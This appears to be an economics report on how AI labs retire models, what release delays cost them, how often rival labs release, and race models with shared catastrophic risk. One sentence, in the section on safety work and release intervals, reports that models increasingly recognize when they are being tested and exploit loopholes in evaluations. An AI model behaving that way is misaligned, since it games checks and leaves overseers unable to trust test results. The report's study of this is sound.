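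Under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI also lets organizations keep using selected older models in ChatGPT for a limited time while they adapt their workflows.

Part of the tail comes from labs' promises to give customers time to switch. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Several Claude models have lasted little longer than that, and Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the dates in their names. The one-year minimum, rather than any attempt to recover training costs, seems to have kept these models on sale.

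Anthropic used to give more notice before retiring models. A version of its *Model Deprecations* from about autumn 2024 guaranteed a year of availability and at least six months' notice, except for the little-used Claude 1 family, which got 60 days. Anthropic gave Opus 3 customers six months' notice in June 2025, but gave Sonnet 3.5 customers only eleven weeks that August. It would have little reason to make models easier to retire if it were trying to earn more from them as they became more expensive.

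OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' notice for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. It appears not to always follow this policy. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. A developer complained on the forum that this was "without required notice."

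The labs' stated reasons for retiring models mostly concern the cost of keeping them in service. Anthropic cites the need "to ensure capacity for new model releases," and OpenAI says it wants to serve its newest models better. In a customer email reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI also mentions reliability and simpler model selection. Companies probably wouldn't say they were reluctant to write off training costs, so the retirement dates are stronger evidence than these explanations.

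OpenAI also tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after it shuts down. The retirement rule would suggest this, because a version that no longer earns enough from ordinary sales can still be worth serving to a customer who pays for the chips.

### Why GPT-4o came back

Users can also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got the model back.

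OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In the same January 29, 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the model's last day in ChatGPT would be February 13. By the time of this announcement, OpenAI had given its newer models more personality and more ways to adjust their tone, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

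That could still be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Business customers kept access to the model until April 3 in custom GPTs, the assistants they had configured for their own purposes.

OpenAI had paid to train GPT-4o long before it first withdrew the model, so the training cost can't explain why it changed its mind twice in six months, but the risk of losing subscribers can. In August, OpenAI risked losing subscribers who cared enough about GPT-4o to cancel. By February, few people still used the model, and the replacements were closer to what those users wanted.

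OpenAI took longer to retire GPT-4o from its API. It removed one GPT-4o model in February 2026 after about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*. It is scheduled to shut down the last text snapshots in January 2027, 32 months after the original release.

Anthropic made a similar exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. The model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's own app and, by request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers find the model particularly compelling, and that the company wants to respect preferences the model expressed before retirement. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because of the cost of serving each one.

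Retirement doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs far less than keeping a model ready to answer users, so a lab can stop serving a model without deleting what it paid to train.

### Reusing the base model

Labs can also keep using a base model after they retire a version built on it. When several versions share a base, no single version has to repay the whole pretraining cost. Suppose pretraining costs $400 million and each version needs another $50 million of post-training. A single version would have to repay $450 million, but with four versions the average is $150 million. Aircraft makers similarly spread development costs over a family of aircraft. However, a fault in a shared base can also pass to every version.

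Labs rarely disclose which versions share a base, but a few cases are documented. According to OpenAI's release notes, o3-pro, released in June 2025, uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share an underlying model. Each pair also shares most or all of the later training. OpenAI describes GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, as a variant of GPT-5 optimized for coding, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two share a base.

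Some evidence suggests that a base model can stay in use after a version built on it is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the app's voice and image features continued to run on different models with "a similar base model," according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. "Similar" could mean the same base or a modified one. In the API, the speech-recognition model gpt-4o-transcribe will stay available six weeks longer than the last GPT-4o text snapshots. Its name suggests a common origin, but OpenAI's schedule doesn't confirm that.

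Models that share a name may also have different bases. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 has a different base from the earlier GPT-5 models, because it has a new knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) and OpenAI reportedly built it on a new architecture. OpenAI has not confirmed that the base is different.

Training costs can affect how long a lab keeps using a base model, because the lab can still avoid the cost of training a replacement. Pretraining a new base is worthwhile when the extra profit from the versions the lab expects to build on it exceeds the cost of the pretraining run. If the run costs $400 million and each version would earn $150 million more than one built on the old base, the lab needs at least three versions to justify it. At $800 million, it needs at least six. More expensive pretraining therefore gives labs a reason to keep each base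 longer and build more versions on it, regardless of what they paid for the old one.

Competition limits how long developers can wait to replace a base model, since rivals with newer ones will take their customers. If Sevilla and colleagues are right that GPT-5.2 uses a new base model, OpenAI replaced its flagship's base after only four months.

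## What does a delayed release cost a lab, and does the training bill change it?

If competition can make a flagship model obsolete in four months, delaying a finished model looks expensive. One argument is that labs therefore have to rush, because customers may stop paying a premium for a model before it has earned back its training cost.

Dean W. Ball, who co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that labs recover a significant fraction of training costs in the few months after a broad release, before competitors appear and margins shrink. He warned that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window."

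Ball was objecting to delays imposed by the US government. That month, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, its newest model, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. He did not argue that labs cut corners on safety, and he thought some caution about public releases was probably wise. He was about to join OpenAI, as FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced eight days earlier, but he wrote that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views.

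Delays cost labs revenue, as Ball says, but a higher training bill doesn't necessarily make a delay more expensive.

### What a month of waiting costs

This example is this reference's own calculation, using the decay rate that Zhang and colleagues derived from OpenRouter sales. A lab has finished a model and could release it today. Because rivals keep improving, the market share the model could win falls by 2.78 log points a year. The market grows by 1.25 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold, which is between the growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The lab discounts future revenue at a rate of 0.10 a year.

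If the lab delays the release by *t* years, the model starts with a smaller share, which multiplies its lifetime revenue by *e*^(−2.78*t*). It also enters a larger market, which multiplies revenue by *e*^(1.25*t*), and the money arrives later, which multiplies its present value by *e*^(−0.10*t*). Together, these effects multiply lifetime revenue by

*e*^(−1.63*t*)

A delay of one week costs the lab about 3 percent of the model's lifetime revenue. One month costs 13 percent, and three months cost 33 percent.

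To convert this to dollars, suppose the model would reach annualized revenue of $2 billion soon after launch. With a lifetime multiple of 0.59, it would bring in $1.18 billion in revenue over its life. At a gross margin of 60 percent, that leaves $708 million to pay for training. The table compares a model that cost $100 million to train with one that cost $1 billion, ignoring other expenses.

| Delay | Lifetime gross profit | Lost through delay | Result if training cost $100 million | Result if training cost $1 billion |
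|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $708 million | None | $608 million | −$292 million |
| One month | $618 million | $90 million | $518 million | −$382 million |
| Three months | $471 million | $237 million | $371 million | −$529 million |

A one-month delay costs $90 million in both cases. The lab has already paid for training, so the training cost lowers the result by the same amount whether the lab waits or not.

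A delay can still determine whether a model earns back its cost. If training had cost $600 million, the lab would make $108 million by releasing the model immediately and lose $129 million by waiting three months. That may matter to a lab that has to show investors a profit on each model, but the delay still costs $237 million.

A lab that releases a model a month late mainly loses the profit the model would have earned in that month, which is about $100 million at an annualized revenue of $2 billion and a 60 percent margin. The model's market share depends on how it compares with the other models on sale at the time, so it should soon reach about the share it would have had by then without the delay.

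A delay could cost the largest labs much more. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so one of its main models could easily earn ten times as much as the one in this example. At the same decay rate, delaying that model by a month would cost about $900 million.

### How much the assumptions matter

The percentage lost is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, the net rate is the number that replaces 1.63 in the formula.

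| Assumption | Net rate | Loss from one month | Loss from three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.63 | 13% | 33% |
| The market does not grow | 2.88 | 21% | 51% |
| The model would hold 27% of the market | 0.92 | 7% | 21% |
| Customers switch half as fast | 0.24 | 2% | 6% |
| Rival labs stop improving too, and the market does not grow during the wait | 0.63 | 5% | 15% |

Without market growth, the percentage lost rises sharply but the dollar amount barely changes. The lifetime multiple falls to 0.40, so the model would earn $480 million after serving costs. A one-month delay would cost $102 million of that, and a three-month delay would cost $246 million.

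A model with a large market share loses that share more slowly. Zhang and colleagues use an average share of 27 percent for a leading developer, and at that share the decay rate is 2.07 log points a year instead of 2.78.

Large companies with negotiated contracts switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, though nobody has measured by how much. If, for illustration, they switched half as fast and the model still earned $708 million over a longer period, a month's delay would cost about $14 million. OpenRouter's customers switch quickly. In the applications that Zhang and colleagues tracked, a new frontier model typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week of appearing on the platform. A lab that sells mainly to such customers starts losing sales almost immediately.

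A delayed lab loses much less share if its rivals also stop improving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each developer would lose 0.53 log points of share a year in that case, to open-weight models that kept advancing. This matters for Ball's argument because the government was holding back more than one lab. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* and *AISN #77*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners from June 26 until July 9. Each lab's delay gave the other some protection. However, a review that applies only to the strongest American models still lets weaker competitors and foreign developers catch up.

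A lab can also improve a model during a delay. To make up for the lost revenue in the original example, it would have to raise the model's capability by about 0.6 units a year, a little under 60 percent of the frontier's pace. That seems achievable with further post-training, but some of those improvements might otherwise have gone into the next version, in which case the lab would only have made them sooner.

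Safety work often does little for benchmark scores, but it can still increase sales. Anthropic first restricted its Mythos-class models to a program for cybersecurity professionals. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), a company executive said Anthropic could release Fable 5 on June 9 because it was more confident in its guardrails. The guardrails also had a commercial cost, because they sent most blocked requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

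### Does the next model have to wait too?

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that holding back a release doesn't stop the lab from working on the next model. He expected OpenAI to keep developing GPT-5.6's successor on the same schedule.

A delayed model has less time to earn money before its successor arrives. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months, so releasing it a month late would have removed about a quarter of that time if GPT-5.2's release date hadn't changed. The delay would have reduced GPT-5's earnings, but OpenAI would have been back on schedule once GPT-5.2 arrived.

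Mowshowitz also argues that the first few weeks of a delay do little harm, because labs need time for other things before a release and many releases feel rushed. In the formula, the first week is the most expensive, but this is compatible with his view because the formula counts only the time after a lab is otherwise ready to release. If a safety review takes three weeks and the lab needs those weeks to prepare its servers anyway, the review loses it no sales. Mowshowitz thinks the danger grows if delays often last for months, though he is mainly concerned with America's lead over China, not one lab's profits.

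### When a new model replaces the lab's own product

The example treats the delayed model as the lab's only product. Most labs already sell an older model, which keeps earning money while the new one is delayed. A release therefore gains the lab the new model's profit minus the profit it loses on older ones.

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a new company would, because the monopolist's new product replaces profits it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. By the same reasoning, a lab that already sells a popular model has less reason to hurry its next release than a newcomer with nothing to sell, leaving aside how rivals might respond.

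In the basic demand model that Zhang and colleagues use, a new version takes customers from other products in proportion to those products' market shares. If a lab has 27 percent of the market, about 27 percent of a new version's sales would come from its own older versions. Assuming equal profit margins, this reduces the cost of a one-month delay from $90 million to about $66 million, and the cost of three months from $237 million to about $173 million. Customers who prefer to stay with one company would make the replacement effect stronger.

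The effect is probably strongest in labs' own apps. A ChatGPT subscriber who gets a better model pays the same price, so OpenAI gains nothing immediately. It gains only if the new model attracts new subscribers, leads people to buy a more expensive plan, or keeps customers who would otherwise have left.

GPT-5's release gives a rough idea of the difference between the profit a new model adds and a lab's total profit. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI's monthly revenue first exceeded $1 billion in July 2025, the month before GPT-5 came out. Revenue then averaged about $1.5 billion a month while GPT-5 was the main model. If GPT-5 caused the entire increase, it added about $500 million of revenue a month, or about $150 million of gross profit at a 30 percent margin. OpenAI's total gross profit at that margin was roughly $450 million a month. Some of the growth would surely have happened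 without GPT-5, but OpenAI might also have lost existing customers if it had offered only its older models.

The cost of a delay also depends on prices. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and $25 for Opus. If a customer switched from Opus to Fable and used the same number of output tokens, half of what it paid for Fable's output would replace revenue Anthropic was already earning from Opus.

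Unlike Arrow's monopolist, an AI lab can't wait indefinitely without losing customers. At the example's decay and growth rates, an older version's revenue would fall by about 12 percent during a one-month delay and 32 percent during a three-month delay. Older products therefore protect a lab much better against a short delay than a long one.

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 suggests that this protection can be substantial. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in May, while it was still withholding its strongest model from general sale. Demand for its older models was growing fast, though nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned by releasing the new one earlier.

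The withdrawal of Fable 5 is weaker evidence. Nineteen days off the market would cost a model about 8 percent of its lifetime revenue under the original assumptions, before allowing for replacement. FutureSearch nevertheless left its median forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, partly because the order did not affect the Opus and Sonnet models behind the company's coding product. That forecast is for nearly a year later and does not measure sales lost in June. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it.

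### What the training bill can change

Labs may still hurry more with expensive models. A more expensive training run usually produces a more capable model, which can earn more, so a delay loses more money. In the demand model, half a unit of extra capability multiplies a small market share by about four, and would do the same to the cost of a delay if prices and margins stayed the same.

But the larger loss comes from the revenue the model would earn, not from its training bill. If the lab had trained the same model for a tenth of the cost, customers would pay just as much for it, and a delay would be just as expensive. A disappointing model that cost $1 billion and reached a run-rate of only $200 million would lose about $9 million from a month's delay. Anyone comparing training costs with release dates would need to account for expected revenue before concluding that expensive training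 makes labs rush.

Labs hurry because they can't later recover the revenue lost to a delay. If the model in the example still earned the full $708 million, but a month later, the lab would lose only a month's interest, or about $6 million. Nearly all of the $90 million loss comes from rivals improving while the lab waits.

Training costs do matter before a run starts. If the lab expects to release the model immediately, it can justify spending up to $708 million on training, leaving aside the release cost. If it expects a three-month delay, the limit falls to $471 million, so the lab should not start a $600 million run.

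This makes Ball's concern more persuasive for future models than for finished ones. Long, predictable delays could make some training runs unprofitable, and he argues that restricted access would also weaken the case for building enormous data centers. The effect is smaller if rival labs have to wait too. With the 15 percent loss from the table of assumptions, the lab could still justify spending about $605 million on training, so the $600 million run would barely be worthwhile.

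### How much harm would a delay have to prevent?

A delay that costs $90 million is worthwhile if it prevents more than $90 million of expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an incident multiplied by the damage it would cause. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce that probability to pay for itself.

| Damage from an incident | One-month delay ($90 million) | Three-month delay ($237 million) |
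|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| $100 billion | 0.09 points | 0.24 points |

A month's delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a $100 billion disaster by about 1 in 1,100. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster that precisely, but someone who thinks a specific repair would make such a disaster even slightly less likely should usually favor the delay. For a fault that could cause $1 billion of damage, the case for delay depends much more on how likely an incident is and how well the repair works.

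A lab may reach a different conclusion because other people would suffer much of the harm. If the lab expects to bear only a tenth of a $10 billion loss, a one-month delay has to reduce the probability of that loss by 9 percentage points to be worthwhile for the lab, but only by 0.9 points to be worthwhile for society as a whole. If the reduction is between those two figures, a lab that considers only its own losses would release the model without the delay, even though the delay would prevent more harm than it costs.

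The lab's own losses from an incident can still be large. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in 2026, according to Evans, so an incident that reduced its value by 10 percent would cost its owners almost $100 billion. A month's delay that cost $900 million would be worthwhile for them if it reduced the probability of that incident by about one percentage point.

A safety fault can also lead the government to take a model off the market. FutureSearch cites reports that the order against Fable 5 followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. FutureSearch also forecasts what Anthropic will be worth once it goes public. After the order, it lowered the bottom of its 80 percent range from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. The median forecast did not fall, so investors'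 expected loss was much smaller than that drop. Still, the forecast suggests that the damage from a fault can go well beyond the sales a lab loses while its model is unavailable.

A delay's cost to society differs from the lab's lost profit. Some of that profit goes to rivals, which isn't a loss to society. But users lose access to a better model, and Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that competition gives users most of the value that new models create. Zhang and colleagues find that these two differences partly cancel. Under their pricing assumptions, a small improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more to society than to the lab. As a rough guide, the one-month delay that costs the lab $90 million would cost society about $105 million. Their estimate leaves out effects beyond the market for AI models, such as the security flaws that defenders could fix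 with an earlier release.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on what the lab does with the time. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, according to FutureSearch. Ball, by contrast, complained that the government was delaying releases without knowing what safety standards it wanted labs to meet. Waiting for the government to decide costs a lab as much as waiting for a repair, and may not make the model any safer. Ball also argued that labs need data from large-scale public use to improve their safeguards. A limited release can provide some of that data and part of the revenue, but a small group of trusted customers may miss faults that millions of users would find.

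## How often do competing labs release, and what do training and safety costs do to the interval?

Labs keep improving their models between releases, so they always have some progress that customers can't buy yet. A lab can sell each small improvement as soon as it is ready, or save up several for one larger release. This choice depends on the costs the lab must pay again for every new version, not on what it has already spent on training.

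### How much progress to save up

Zhang and colleagues first consider a lab whose rivals stand still. Its unreleased capability grows at a steady rate *g*. Let *Δ* be the gap in capability between its best unreleased model and the one on sale, *G*(*Δ*) the extra profit per year from releasing the better model, and *r* the discount rate. The release cost, *C*, covers evaluation, safety work and setting up servers. If the lab waits *t* years, *Δ* equals *g* × *t*, and the release is worth this much today:

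*e*^(−*rt*) × (*G*(*Δ*) / *r* − *C*)

The formula treats the extra profit as permanent, as it would be if rivals never caught up. The lab should release the model when this value peaks, which happens when

*g* × *G*′(*Δ*) = *r* × (*G*(*Δ*) − *r* × *C*)

where *G*′(*Δ*) is the extra annual profit from one more unit of progress. The left side reflects what the lab gains by waiting a little longer for a better model, and the right side what it loses because the extra profit starts later. A higher release cost makes the right side smaller, since waiting also postpones that cost. The lab therefore saves up more progress and releases less often.

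Very small releases also earn little. In the study's demand model, a lab with 27 percent of the market gains 5.7 percentage points of share from its first 0.1 units of extra capability, 6.3 from the second 0.1 and 6.7 from the third. The gains keep growing until the lab has half the market.

The formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. This report's calculation from the formula uses the study's estimates (a starting share of 27 percent, a discount rate of 10 percent and a gross margin of 60 percent) and gives a wait of about 20 months between releases. A release cost of 1 percent of the market's annual revenue would lengthen the wait by less than a day, and a cost equal to a full year's revenue would add little more than a month. Real labs release much more often than every 20 months, because their rivals keep improving their models.

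### Bundled changes and minor updates

If every release needs an expensive evaluation, a lab has a reason to bundle changes into fewer releases. Each evaluation then has to cover more changes, and customers wait longer for safety fixes that are already finished.

If only major releases need a full evaluation, labs have an incentive to split major upgrades into minor ones. Suppose a full evaluation costs $20 million and a light one costs $2 million. A lab that splits a major upgrade into four minor releases pays $8 million for evaluations instead of $20 million, but the combined upgrade never gets a full evaluation.

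There is little public evidence that labs deliberately choose a model's label to save work. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get its own card. The description was reasonable because the model did not surpass OpenAI's best reasoning models. The case shows that a model's label can determine how much a lab publishes, but not that OpenAI chose the label to save work.

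A model's version number may not show whether it has a new base model. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had one, although its name suggests a modest update. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. Companies therefore have a lot of freedom to decide which changes need a full evaluation.

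A well-written rule can remove the advantage of splitting a release into small updates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, not with the previous release, so small updates added up until they triggered a new assessment. One was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

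### A game between two labs

Zhang and colleagues also model two identical labs that respond to each other. Each lab's position is how many months its current version is behind the research frontier, from 0 to 36. The frontier advances every month, whatever the labs do. Each month, both labs choose at the same time whether to release a new version. A lab that releases pays the release cost and catches up with the frontier, while a lab that waits falls another month behind. Customers divide their spending between the two labs and an open-weight alternative.

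A release rule specifies whether a lab releases at each combination of the two labs' positions. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of rules where neither lab could do better by changing only its own. The table shows how often each lab releases in equilibrium, and what would happen if the labs formed a cartel to maximize their joint profit or a planner chose the release dates to maximize profit plus buyers' gains.

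| Release cost (share of the market's annual revenue) | Competing labs | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 a year | 4 a year | 12 a year |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1% to 3% | No equilibrium | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The competing labs never release in the same month. At the three lowest costs, a release by one lab follows the other's by a month or two. Every release puts a different lab in front, which happens 12 times a year at the lowest cost and 8 times at the next two. The labs take turns because staying exactly level with a rival is never the best choice. A lab that moves 0.3 units ahead of equal rivals raises its share from 27 to 46 percent, while one that falls 0.3 units behind drops to 14 percent.

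At costs between 1 and 3 percent, the labs' best responses cycle. Whenever one lab adopts its best rule, the other wants to change its own, which makes the first want to change again. Labs could still make sensible choices in this range, for example by varying their timing unpredictably, but the analysis covers only fixed rules.

The game's release costs are loosely based on training runs of $100 million to $1 billion, so they can include a final training run that the lab has yet to pay for. If two labs each earned $68 billion a year, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, a run of $400 million to $1 billion would cost 0.3 to 0.7 percent of their combined annual revenue, which is near the top of the table.

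In this game, how often labs release depends on the release cost relative to revenue. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has recently grown faster than the cost of the largest training runs. If that continues, labs will have a reason to release more often even though each run costs more.

### How often labs actually release

Zhang and colleagues report that leading developers release models four to six times a year. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Across all developers, a model in the top tenth for capability appears about eleven times a year, and one in the top quarter appears roughly every two weeks.

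This agreement supports the game only weakly, because labs don't publish their release costs. The researchers roughly estimate these costs at between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of annual revenue. Across that range, the game predicts anywhere from six releases a year to fewer than two, with a gap in the middle.

Actual releases also come closer together than the game predicts. Anthropic released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in 116 weeks of data, and the median gap between a rival's release and the Anthropic release that followed was one week. If Anthropic had timed its releases independently of its rivals, the median gap would have been about four weeks, by this reference's calculation. Labs may hold finished models until a rival releases one, but eight releases are too few to rule out chance.

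### What safety work does to the interval

Raising the cost of a release from 0.6 to 0.8 percent of combined revenue does not change the number of releases in the game. With combined revenue of $136 billion, that increase is about $270 million per release. In the table, releases fall to 1.5 a year only when the cost reaches 4 percent, or about $5.4 billion. The model works in whole months, so it can miss small changes, but an evaluation costing tens of millions of dollars is unlikely to slow a large lab much.

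Evaluation can delay each release without lengthening the interval between releases. Suppose a lab finishes a version every three months and tests each one for two months while engineers work on the next. The lab can still release every three months, although customers get each version two months later. The interval grows only if an evaluation uses staff or chips that the next version needs.

Testing may become more expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so labs may need to do more work to have the same confidence in the results.

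The planner in the game releases versions two to three times as often as the competing labs, or 1.5 to 2 times as often with a higher estimate of buyers' price sensitivity. Neither result shows that society would benefit from faster releases, because the planner counts buyers' gains but not accidents.

Suppose instead that each release risks harming other people, and that labs ignore this risk. A planner would count the expected harm as part of the release cost. The table implies that if the expected harm were about 3 percent of annual revenue, the planner would choose four releases a year, as the labs do. With combined revenue of $136 billion, that is about $4 billion per release, equivalent to a 4 percent chance of a $100 billion accident. If the expected harm were greater, labs would be releasing too often.

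This calculation assumes that the danger comes from each release. If it comes instead from how fast capability grows, splitting the same progress into more releases might not add danger, and smaller steps might even be safer.

### When a disaster would hurt every lab

Other economic models assume that developing AI too fast could cause a disaster for every lab. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, and the winner's safety level is the probability that everyone avoids a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

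Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or hostility between them can increase the danger, and that it also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Large differences in capability reduce the danger, because giving up a little safety is then less likely to decide who wins. Each team in their model chooses only once, so the model can't show how labs respond to one another's releases.

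*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability advances.

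The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, staying level with safety. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk:

| Effective hazard | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
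| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing themselves. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth while its rival keeps advancing. Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing themselves, but neither can bring that about alone if the other is determined to race.

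Secrecy makes it harder for firms to pace themselves. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is between the limits, firms may be able to pace themselves only if the delay between progress and reaction is short enough. Fewer releases could therefore make a race more likely if labs keep stronger models private for longer without disclosing their progress.

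Visibility also matters in the earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress would not be worth the danger even if its rival stood still. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster would hurt both firms equally, whichever caused it. The size of the disaster then cancels out when a firm compares moving first with moving second. Firms may deploy a system even when they expect to lose from doing so, and a larger possible disaster makes such cases more common. Tan proposes making firms liable for the harm or having the winner share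 the prize.

The two approaches differ mainly on whether one firm's restraint changes what its rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival may slow down too, whereas in Tan's model it will deploy anyway, so waiting offers no protection. Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything doesn't fit today's market well. On OpenRouter, several developers share the revenue, and the weekly leader changed eleven times in the data Zhang and colleagues examined. The assumption might fit a future race for a system that gives its owner a lasting advantage.

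### How much could a common speed limit slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a fixed 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

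A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage from finishing a month earlier and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points. Labs choosing one speed together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because they would count all of the danger and their relative positions would stay the same.

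With these numbers, racing labs finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule could slow labs under those assumptions, not how fast they will race. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

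In Gan's model, labs respond to more safety spending by speeding up. When every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but labs increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. Gan expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it calls for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

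A lab that slows down on its own doesn't reduce the risk much. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

Training costs play almost no role in these results. Development has no direct cost in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and the labs in Gan's model don't pay for their computing power. Expensive training could still affect a race by limiting how many labs can take part.

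### Do high training costs keep competitors out?

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked why some industries stay concentrated as they grow. Suppose customers spend *S* in total, and entering the market costs a fixed amount *K*. In one standard model of competition, each of *N* equal firms earns *S* / *N*² before paying for entry. Firms keep entering until this profit falls to *K*, so the number of firms is the square root of *S* / *K*. If *K* is 4, the market has room for five firms when *S* is 100 and ten when *S* is 400.

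Sutton argued that firms in some industries can win customers by spending more on research or advertising. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so the cost of competing grows with the market. He called such costs endogenous because firms' choices determine them. If the cost *K* rises from 4 to 16 while market size *S* rises from 100 to 400, there is still room for only five firms.

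AI training looks like a cost of this kind. Traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but only three developers held more than 5 percent of paid revenue throughout the last year of archived data. However, data from one marketplace over less than three years can't establish Sutton's pattern, and customers' habits and the supply of chips could also keep the market concentrated.

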